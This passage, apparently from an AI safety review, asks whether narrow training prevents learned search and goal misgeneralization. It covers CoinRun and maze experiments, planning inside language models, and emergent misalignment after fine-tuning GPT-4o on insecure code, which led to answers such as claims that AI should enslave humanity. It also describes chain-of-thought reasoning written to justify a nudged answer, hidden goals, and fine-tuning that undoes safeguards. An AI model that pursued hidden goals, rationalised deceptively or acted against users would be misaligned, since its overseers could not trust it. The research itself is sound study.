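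Seth and colleagues then trained agents on ten sets of Banyan tasks in a row. In one version, each set used 16 layouts and 16 recipe structures, and the agents' success rate at the end of each set rose from about 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. In another version, with 256 layouts and 256 structures, the success rate hardly dropped when the tasks changed, but it also hardly improved, from 79% at the end of the third set to 81% at the end of the tenth. Between these two versions, the final success rate fell steadily as variety increased.

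The agents in the more varied version were still learning. Their success rate on the first set rose from 77% to 93% while they practised the other nine. Seth and colleagues conclude that these agents kept improving at what all the tasks had in common, but at the expense of what was specific to the current ones. The effect persisted with larger networks, a transformer and three continual-learning methods, and it also appeared in Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles.

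A developer who plans to retrain a system regularly for new jobs might therefore do better with moderate variety than with maximum variety. The results don't support extremely narrow training, because the version that worked best still had 256 combinations of layout and structure, and the agents with the least variety coped badly with change. All three test domains were far simpler than real work. Seth and colleagues tried the possible remedies one at a time, so a combination might work. They also note that very large networks might behave differently.

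### Specialists and general models at real work

People disagree about whether specialisation makes AI systems less capable on real tasks. Michaud and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most competent AI system in any domain was a general one, and that the best models for mathematics and coding, for example, also knew about Roman history and home cooking. They also wrote that most domain-specific models were general models with further training, rather than models trained from scratch.

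In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It greatly improved on earlier methods with a design and training specific to that problem. They doubt that a system trained both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry could match a specialist at either.

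Part of their argument is theoretical. The "No Free Lunch" theorem implies that no single learning method is best for every problem, so a method has to suit its problem to do well. They also cite negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a model worse at another because the two compete for the same parameters. They argue that, with a limited budget, a system trained on a few tasks should do better at them than one trained on many.

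The theorem is of limited help here because it covers all possible problems, including ones with no structure in common, whereas the problems people care about often share structure. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when they do. The budget argument also assumes that both systems have the same budget, but a company can sell a general model to far more customers than a protein predictor, so it can afford to spend much more on training the general model.

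Zeng and colleagues ran a more direct test in mathematics. Starting from the same language model with 1.5 billion parameters, they trained one copy on their 400 varied environments and another on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 difficult mathematical problems. The copy with varied training did better on tests of programming and general reasoning, as one would expect. But the specialised data gave this model no advantage even in mathematics, where the copy with varied training did better on two of the tests and about equally well on competition problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. On average, it was about two percentage points ahead.

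The model was small, and the comparison covers only the last stage of training, but its result is consistent with the programming study in which problems of four types were at least as useful as real competition problems. Some of the skill a model needs in both mathematics and coding seems to come from practice at other tasks.

Predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, by contrast, requires neither a command of English nor a plan for reaching a distant goal. Weather forecasting is similar, because the system predicts what the atmosphere will do and can't choose actions to influence it. Developers can probably restrict such systems to one field without giving up much that the task requires, but these systems are also the least likely to learn general-purpose search without that restriction.

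Board games require planning, and specialist systems play them extremely well. Goldfeder and colleagues observe that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human player ever. But the strongest chess programs, such as Stockfish and the full version of Leela Chess Zero, rely on search that programmers wrote by hand. Hubinger and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement as an alternative to learned search, and in chess it keeps performance high.

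Hand-written search works well in chess because programmers can state the rules exactly and the program can try out moves without consequences. It is much harder to write for research mathematics or building software to a customer's description. The number of possible next steps is enormous, and the person setting the task may describe it in ordinary language that refers to anything from tax law to hospital rotas. A narrow system for this work would have to learn both how to plan and a lot about the world.

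Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialist systems, but they are not proposing narrow training in the safety sense. They want systems that can quickly learn any important task, and they expect such systems to draw on generic knowledge and plan with world models. They also count a large model as specialised if it sends each question to a different subset of its parameters. That may make the model more accurate or cheaper to run, but the model still has all the abilities that its broad training produced.

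How much capability a narrow system must give up depends partly on what makes general models good at particular tasks. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a general model is a large collection of mechanisms, each for a different task, then a much smaller model with only the relevant mechanisms could be just as good in its own field. They have tried to make such models by cutting parts out of larger ones. If the general model's ability comes from a single general algorithm, a narrow system of the same strength may be very hard to build.

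The results in mathematics suggest that at least some of the ability is shared. Zeng and colleagues expected practice at varied puzzles to teach general habits of reasoning, such as dividing a problem into parts, checking an answer and going back after a mistake. These habits are useful in almost any difficult task, but going back to try another option is also a basic part of search. So in fields like mathematics and coding, the varied training that a developer would remove to prevent general-purpose search may also be what makes the model good at its job.

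## Does narrow training make the learned goal less reliable?

Narrow training can make a model's goal less reliable because it removes situations in which the intended goal and other goals would lead to different actions. The 2019 proposal is meant to keep search from forming. If search forms anyway, as it did in Sokoban, a narrow set of tasks does not determine what the model searches for.

### Counting the goals that fit

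Hubinger and colleagues give an example much like the maze with the green arrow. An agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward.

At least three goals fit the training data, because the agent could be aiming for doors, red things, or only red doors. Adding red objects that earn nothing would count against "something red", because an agent that visits them wastes time, but it wouldn't count against "red door". Adding mazes whose only door is blue would count against both "something red" and "red door", because an agent with either goal would ignore that door and miss the reward.

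Each additional feature that a developer keeps fixed to discourage search, such as the layout, the colours or the starting position, adds candidates for the learned goal. If the doors are also always in the top right corner, then any one, any two or all three of the features could define the goal, which makes seven candidates. With k features that always occur together there are 2ᵏ − 1, so ten features give 1,023 candidates, of which the developer wants one. These candidates aren't equally likely, since training favours some features over others.

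Hubinger and colleagues call this problem unidentifiability, and they describe a version of it that arises even when the training data show what is being rewarded. In their example, a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and the reward arrives when the lamp lights. The delay shows that the reward depends on the lamp rather than the button press. But an agent whose goal is to press the button and an agent whose goal is to light the lamp will both press the button as often as they can. Because the base optimizer selects only on behaviour, it can favour one agent over the other only if training includes situations in which they would act differently.

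*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a result about two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training situation. In some other situation, every policy that is optimal for the second goal is very bad for the first. If training can produce any capable agent that behaves optimally on the training data, it can produce one that pursues the second goal. The proof shows that this can happen but not how often, which depends on which goals training tends to favour.

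A simple environment, such as a bare maze with one door, has the advantage of offering few wrong goals to learn. Hubinger and colleagues expect complex environments to contain more stand-ins for the intended goal, and to reward a model more for using them, because a good stand-in saves computation at run time. The danger therefore comes less from simplicity than from features that never vary separately during training.

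### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal that matched the intended one in training. They used a version of CoinRun, the obstacle game used in the experiments on numbers of levels. The only reward was for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the character could reach.

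The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin, though it often picked the coin up by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained the same way on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, while a simple program that only runs and jumps to the right got it in 55.5%. The agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters could account for the difference.

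Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomizing more reduced it further. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to seek coins anywhere.

A little variety in training is not always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In a maze task, an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear during training, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

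The CoinRun levels varied widely in other respects, because a program generated a different layout for each one. The varied layouts taught the agent to handle obstacles, but they did not train it to pursue the coin itself. A developer who varies the layout but keeps the goal in the same position therefore gets a skilled agent without knowing what goal it has learned.

Preventing search would not have solved the problem either, because an agent can run to the right without comparing plans. Langosco and colleagues do not claim that their agents were mesa-optimizers.

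### Choosing levels that separate the goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked how a developer can find the informative levels without knowing in advance which wrong goal to look for. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the wrong goal can score poorly on it under the intended goal. They first show why ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that ignores the intended goal in those levels loses at most 0.01 from its average score, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may well end with that agent.

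They propose training on regret instead, which for a policy π in a level θ is

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected score and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary, usually another program, keeps selecting levels where the agent's regret is high. If the agent ignores the cheese, moving the cheese away from the corner produces a lot of regret, so the adversary will choose such levels until the agent learns to look for cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret scores within ε of the best possible average on any mixture of the available levels, however rare the distinguishing ones were at first.

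The researchers tested this in three small maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Under ordinary random sampling, agents in two of the games pursued the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third game, about 1% was enough. In one of the games that needed 10%, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The most advanced version, which edits levels as well as selecting them and is given the best possible score for each, succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

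A developer will rarely know the best possible score. When the same version had to estimate that score from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than random sampling in a game about collecting keys to open chests. Good scores were hard to reach by chance in that game's distinguishing levels, so the program underestimated the best possible score there and chose the wrong levels.

The method also needs distinguishing levels and a correct reward in them. When the original set had no such levels, the method worked only if the edits could create some. A developer who narrows training by shrinking the whole space of situations has removed the levels the adversary would look for. Collecting more data from the remaining space is a poor substitute. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that, in tests on artificial data, raising a measure of the diversity of environments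 from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the score for recovering the right feature from 0.20 to 1.0. Using ten times as many samples also helped, but less.

Varying the training levels to correct the learned goal partly conflicts with the aim of preventing search. In the 2019 toy model, having more instances that need different responses favours search, and each new position for the cheese adds such instances. The conflict may be mild where a small share of informative levels is enough to correct the goal, as in CoinRun. In the cheese maze, correcting the goal required a wide range of cheese positions, and that kind of variation makes a memorised route useless.

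### Can a developer inspect the goal instead?

Ambiguous training data would matter less if a developer could read a model's goal from its internal workings, but narrow training may make that harder too. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) propose a "diversity hypothesis" that interpretable features tend to arise in a network if and only if its training is diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. A feature here is a pattern of internal activity that responds to something in the input, such as an enemy or a coin.

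The idea came from a network trained on CoinRun with an unlimited variety of levels. The network had features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws, and one of these was checked by editing the network to make it blind to buzzsaws. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. In a network trained on only 100 levels, the corresponding features responded to irrelevant background objects, and the network seemed to have memorised how long each level lasted.

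They then tried seven different numbers of levels, training two networks for each. Two researchers separately judged how many of eight features in each network made sense. Each average below covers the four combinations of network and judge.

| Training levels | Average share of features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 13% | 6–23% |
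| 1,000 | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 70–96% |

Most of the rise came between 1,000 and 10,000 levels, roughly where the networks also became good at new levels. Hilton and colleagues' explanation for this is that without diverse training, nothing pushes a network to develop features general enough for a person to recognise.

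The evidence is thin, and Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". The judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. When a network had trained on 100 levels, their scores for it differed by as much as 44 percentage points. Adding variety to the game's pictures also failed to make one standard visualisation method work, which suggests that variety helps only where the task requires the network to deal with it. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement directly.

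Even readable features may not reveal the goal. The coin feature seemed to show that the network valued coins, but when other researchers tested the same network in levels with moved coins, it ran past them to the end. Langosco and colleagues let their own agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, and in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it kept going right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest value to standing at the wall. The agent's actions and its value estimates reflected different wrong goals, so a developer who relied on the estimates would have wrongly predicted what the agent would do.

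A developer can avoid some of this problem by choosing a model that people can read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which are sequences of explicit tests on the input. It uses one to detect goal misgeneralization in a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner during training. After further training with random goal positions, the tree solved the varied versions and remained readable. However, a tree small enough to read may be too simple for tasks that need a large network.

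### When is failure merely incompetent?

A good reply to the whole objection is that a wrong goal is most dangerous in a system that can still pursue it in unfamiliar conditions, and sufficiently narrow training may not produce such a system. Langosco and colleagues list diverse training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization. Without it, they say, agents tend to memorise simple sequences of actions that stop working when conditions change. Such an agent can cause accidents, but it can't competently pursue a wrong goal in the new conditions.

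A grid-world example illustrates the difference. It uses a formula to compare two explanations of an agent's path, either that the agent is heading for some square or that it is following fixed responses. The formula gives a probability of over 99.9% that the behaviour is goal-directed for an agent that reliably goes to where the goal used to be, and about 7% for an agent that has memorised one route and gets stuck when it starts somewhere else.

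Incompetent failure can still do harm in some jobs. A memorised policy that controls a lorry could kill someone by repeating a turn in the wrong place. But its failures do not become more effective as the system becomes more capable.

The reply depends on training being narrow in the respects that build skill. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied a case where only the goal was narrow. They trained 108 agents to reach either one particular object, such as a red cross, or one object and then another, with a new maze in every episode. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, many of which included colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

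The agents had fairly consistent preferences among other objects when their usual object was missing. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs of objects to give each object a score for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training on only one or two objects had given these agents a ranking of many others, although the rewards did not require one.

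The ranking of features mostly followed shape rather than colour. But in one of the maze experiments by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that every network will favour the same feature. Correcting the goal later isn't straightforward either. Brown and Young found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked.

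The objection is therefore strongest when a system has had enough varied practice to act competently in new places, but the defining features of its goal always occurred together in training. It also applies only if conditions change, because in situations like those in training, the intended goal and the wrong one lead to the same actions. The reply is strongest where layouts, starting positions and sequences of events vary too little for transferable skill to develop. Between these cases, restricting the domain can still limit the damage, since a chess network with the wrong goal can only play chess badly, while a shipping system could misdirect real cargo.

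Developers can't easily tell which case applies. The deeper agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained on just 100 CoinRun levels still completed about two thirds of new ones, so training that looks very narrow may leave enough skill for a wrong goal to matter. None of these experiments varied the number of layouts and the variety of goal positions together, so they don't show whether a developer could keep the layouts few enough to prevent search while varying the goal's position enough to make the goal clear.

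## Does broad pretraining undo the effect of narrow training?

In language models, broad pretraining mostly does undo the effect of narrow training. Developers of specialised language models usually take a general model, already trained on a large part of the internet, and fine-tune it on one field such as law or customer service. Fine-tuning changes what the model does by default and can weaken abilities that the new job doesn't need, but it rarely seems to remove a way of solving problems that the model learned in pretraining. In some experiments, very narrow fine-tuning also changed a model's behaviour far outside the field it was fine-tuned on.

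"Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) concentrated on reinforcement learning and said little about models trained only to predict. One reader commented on this omission and thought that such a model could also become a mesa-optimizer if its data were diverse enough, and that AI developers might overlook this because it seems counterintuitive. Large language models fit this description well, because in pretraining they predict the next word of extremely varied text. People wrote most of that text, often while planning or solving problems.

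### Plans inside the network

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A model that improvises would look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

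When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the new line ended in "a powerful habit", so the plan had also influenced the words before the rhyme. In 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems examined, though their tools may have missed some.

Later studies disagree about how common this is, partly because they count different things as a plan. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in a model's activations between first lines ending in one rhyme, such as "pain", and first lines ending in another, such as "sick". They then added a slightly magnified version of this difference to the activations at the end of a first line and let the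 model continue. In all but the models worst at rhyming, the second line used the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

The earlier words of the second line also changed. One model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", and after the edit it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models, even those with 1 billion parameters.

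However, in most of the models the edit worked only at the last word of the first line. That word determines the rhyme, so a model could look back at it when needed, without planning ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) therefore examined the line break itself, in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a simple probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break.

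But a probe shows only that information is present. When Ma and Rui replaced these activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, only Google's Gemma-3-27B regularly switched to that rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The replacement had little effect on the other models, which had information about the rhyme at the line break but took the rhyme from the original word.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require a plan to cause a later word and to shape the text before that word so that the word fits. A simple case is the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on a noun the model has not yet written. They gave five Qwen-3 models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant".

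Only the largest model reliably wrote "an" where it was correct, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" were active in the largest model before it chose the article, and switching off such planning features made "an" less likely. When Hanna and Ameisen made the planning features five times as strong in sentences that models had got wrong, the models did much better. Lack of knowledge does not explain the small models' failures, because in a similar task about counting animals they worked out that one dog was left but wrote "there are 1 dog".

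The same models planned very little in couplets. The largest found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, mostly by looking back at the first line as it neared the end of the second. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme by editing features at the end of the first line. But the words the model then wrote before the new rhyme made that rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did.

These results fall well short of general-purpose search. Preparing for a word is different from comparing alternatives, although Claude's two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", come fairly close. Different tasks also seem to use separate mechanisms. In one model, Maar and colleagues found that the components that carried the rhyme contributed little when the model planned the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen describe the abilities they found as piecemeal, with common tasks learned first, rather than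 as a single mechanism for every goal. However, planning increased with model size in these studies, and the models were much smaller than today's leading ones.

### What instruction tuning adds

Planning could have come from pretraining or from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has had only pretraining, with the version that Google fine-tuned to follow instructions.

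The researchers used short programming problems, including one that required sorting a list of school subjects and marks by mark. The program has to sort by the second element of each pair, which is number 1 because Python counts from zero. In the tuned model, features for the upcoming "1" were already active several steps earlier, when it wrote a comma. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, and the program failed its test.

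Nainani and colleagues took 60 problems the tuned model could solve. They classified it as planning on 13 and improvising on 11, and the rest were unclear. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often still planned, but badly. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, it prepared for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, it produced the right formula.

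They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but does not create it. The comparison favours the tuned model because it used only problems that model had solved, and there were only 24 of them. But other models show a similar pattern. Maar and colleagues found planning in both base and tuned versions, with stronger signs in the tuned ones. Hanna and Ameisen found that the base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while the tuned models were better at the counting task, which involves arithmetic.

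A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model therefore starts with one that can already plan a little, and the method of fine-tuning may affect whether it plans more. In pretraining, a model continues from the correct text. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an accountant", it still continues from "an". In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of its output. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may put more pressure on models to plan. That pressure would apply even if all the tasks came from one field.

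### Search written out in words

Language models can also search in their chain of thought, the text they write before answering, by constructing options, checking them against a goal and rejecting those that fail. Suppose a model has to make 30 from the numbers 4, 6 and 9. It may write that 4 × 6 + 9 is 33, which is too high, and then try 9 × 4 − 6, which is 30.

Search inside the network has to do all of this in the activations, before the model produces a word. The fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take. *Searching for Search* adds that information in a transformer can't go back to an earlier layer, so if a search has to evaluate several options one after another, the network needs to learn the evaluation procedure again in different layers. The Sokoban agent had an advantage here because its design reused the same layers.

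Writing the search out removes most of these limits, because the model runs all its layers again for each new word. Written search also comes much closer to the definition of general-purpose search than the rhyming mechanisms do. A user can describe almost any goal in ordinary language, and the same model will try to plan how to reach it.

How readily a model does this depends partly on what it learned before reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with about 3 billion parameters, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a number game like the one above. Qwen improved far more than Llama. Before this training, Qwen tended to check its work and backtrack, while Llama rarely did. Llama caught up when the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of these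 habits, even if the examples ended in wrong answers.

A written search is easier to supervise because people can read it. Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers have read models' chains of thought and caught the models pursuing hidden goals. A developer can also limit how much a model writes. But the text may not describe how the model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models then wrote reasoning that justified it. In these cases the conclusion came first, so the written reasoning was not a search for the answer, though it looked like one.

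### One example, or one game

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that a second stage of training on a single problem substantially improved a language model's reasoning, and even matched the results of training on thousands of problems. The improvement extended to other domains and continued after the model had learned to solve the problem. The model also reflected on its own work more often.

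The toy model of 2019 seems to predict the opposite, since a single instance should favour stored responses. But it assumes that training starts from nothing and has to spend f(x) bits on finding a search procedure. If pretraining has already produced one, the second stage doesn't have to pay this cost. Each instance then receives

P/N + x

bits, which is more than P/N for any number of instances. In the earlier example with N = 5, stored responses gave 200 bits, and full search gave only 80. With a ready-made search procedure worth 80 bits, the total is 280. Narrowing the second stage therefore gives the model no reason to stop searching, unless search costs too much at run time.

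Practice at a single game can also have wide effects. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter base model by having it play Kuhn poker, a three-card form of poker, against itself. The model's results in mathematics and general reasoning each improved by 8% to 9%, although the game contains no mathematics problems. The researchers attribute this to habits such as going through possible cases one at a time and calculating the expected value of a move. Both habits are useful for choosing among options in almost any field.

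### Insecure code and general misbehaviour

Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model's general conduct worse. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

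A model fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally. So did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code after the requests were edited so that users asked for the flaws for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't have caused the change in behavior, which apparently came from what the code implied about the assistant. As with the red door, the training data is ambiguous, because all 6,000 original examples fit both "put flaws in programs" and "act against the user".

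*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025), a later paper from OpenAI, looks for the cause inside the model. It identifies a feature that is especially active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. On this account, the model had learned to represent such characters in pretraining, and training on insecure code only made the representation more active.

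Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied why training on a narrow habit can change a model's behaviour more generally, using models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. To produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise it for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training led to general misbehaviour, which was a more stable solution and needed smaller changes to the parameters. Similarly, small networks tend to learn to calculate answers rather than store them when calculating takes smaller parameters.

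Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. It shows that a narrow dataset does not guarantee a narrow change when the model already contains broad concepts that fit the data. It is not evidence of search, since a model can give malicious answers without planning anything, and most of this model's answers were still normal.

### Old abilities or new ones?

Many researchers think a narrow second stage mainly brings out abilities the base model already had. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* draws this conclusion from its result, on the grounds that one problem could hardly have taught the model so much.

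Yue and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often solved more of the problems. Reinforcement learning seemed to have made good solutions more frequent without adding many new ones, and may even have made some rare solutions less likely.

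In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer on varied tasks and reached a different conclusion. Their model solved some problems that its base model never solved in any number of attempts. The two results may be compatible, since a short second stage might mostly select among existing abilities while a long and varied one adds to them.

Neither view is reassuring for a developer who wants to avoid general-purpose search. If narrow training only brings out existing abilities, then pretraining has already created the problem, and the developer would have to intervene earlier, for instance by filtering the pretraining data. If narrow training creates abilities that work in many fields, then keeping the training narrow does not prevent general abilities. The first view does suggest that a developer could avoid making the problem worse by choosing a second stage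 that does not reward planning, such as imitation of short factual answers.

### What narrow fine-tuning wears away

Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other things. When Xi and colleagues trained a model to move around a grid, it became much worse at online shopping. If such losses were deep and permanent, a long second stage of narrow training might eventually limit general-purpose search.

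Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, examined whether abilities that seem lost after fine-tuning are actually gone. They used small networks and artificial tasks, so they knew exactly which abilities pretraining had produced, and looked inside the networks after fine-tuning. An ability that seemed to have disappeared was usually still there. Fine-tuning had added a small change, which they call a "wrapper", that hid the old ability or redirected its output. A little further training on a related task brought the ability back much faster than a network could have learned it from scratch.

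The misaligned models also recovered quickly when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned them on a few hundred harmless examples. This helps a developer who wants to repair a model, but it also means that a second training stage that suppresses unwanted behaviour may be just as easy to reverse.

Eroded ability therefore seems recoverable in most of the cases researchers have examined closely. Longer or more forceful fine-tuning might destroy more, and small networks trained on artificial tasks are an imperfect guide to large language models. Nobody seems to have traced a language model's planning mechanisms before and after a long, narrow second stage of training, as Nainani and colleagues did for instruction tuning. Until someone does, a poor score outside the specialist field is weak evidence that a fine-tuned model has lost the ability to plan there.

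### The growing number of training environments

Developers of AI agents are making the later stages of training broader. The Procgen benchmark of 2019 had 16 environments, all games. In 2025, Zeng and colleagues built 400 environments for reasoning problems, and DeepSeek reported that it had generated more than 1,800 environments, with 85,000 prompts, to train its V3.2 model as an agent. That September, TechCrunch wrote that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over a billion dollars on environments within a year.

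These counts are only roughly comparable, because one environment may be an exercise in sorting lists and another an entire shop, but the direction is clear. This variety helps a model cope with tasks it has not seen before, which is why developers want it and narrow training avoids it.

A company that fine-tunes one of these agents for a single field therefore starts with a model already trained on very varied text and on reaching goals in hundreds or thousands of settings. The training on goals may matter more for search, because it requires the agent to choose actions whose results come much later, as the Sokoban agent did.

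## Can the pretraining data themselves be narrowed?

Developers can narrow pretraining data, and a model trained on text that omits a subject can still lack knowledge of it after a good deal of later training. But filtering mostly removes knowledge. Search is useful in almost every subject, so a model can still learn to search from the subjects that remain. Leaving out data about people has the same weakness. Cutting down a model after broad training might remove search in principle, but it tends to keep whatever the remaining task uses.

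### Filtering out a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch after filtering out biology text that might help someone make a weapon. They measured the effect with questions about related but harmless facts, such as how researchers modify viruses.

Their filter used a list of key terms that another language model had drawn up from about 24,000 documents. The stricter version discarded every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored nearly half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

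The unfiltered model answered about half the questions correctly in a public four-option multiple-choice test, only slightly better than always choosing the longest answer, which scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the other options, and the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a later stage of training that scrambles a model's internal activity on an unwanted subject. Filtering caused no apparent loss on tests of other subjects, common sense and reading.

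The filtered models also remained resistant to learning the missing material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning tends to hide an ability under a "wrapper", since a model that never learned the material has much less hidden ability to uncover.

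O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that the harmless documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

### Filtering word by word

Filtering out whole documents wastes data when only a few sentences are unwanted, and it can miss short passages that matter. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, as a stand-in for removing a dangerous ability while keeping a closely related useful one.

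A small classifier used the words on both sides of each token to label it as medical or not, since a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. In one version of the method, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, the tokens were also replaced with a blank placeholder.

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered data and compared each with unfiltered models to see how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. To match the largest model trained with placeholders, an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the computing that model had used. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

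The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their answers to everyday health questions were at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Biology scores fell slightly, but scores in other sciences and the humanities did not.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical text until they predicted it as well as the model trained on unfiltered data did. At the largest size, the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much text as a model whose medical knowledge the researchers had tried to erase after training. With document filtering, the model needed only 1.5 times as much. For all the methods, larger models needed less retraining relative to the computing spent on pretraining, so a developer can't assume that even larger models will be as well protected.

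### Could a filter remove search?

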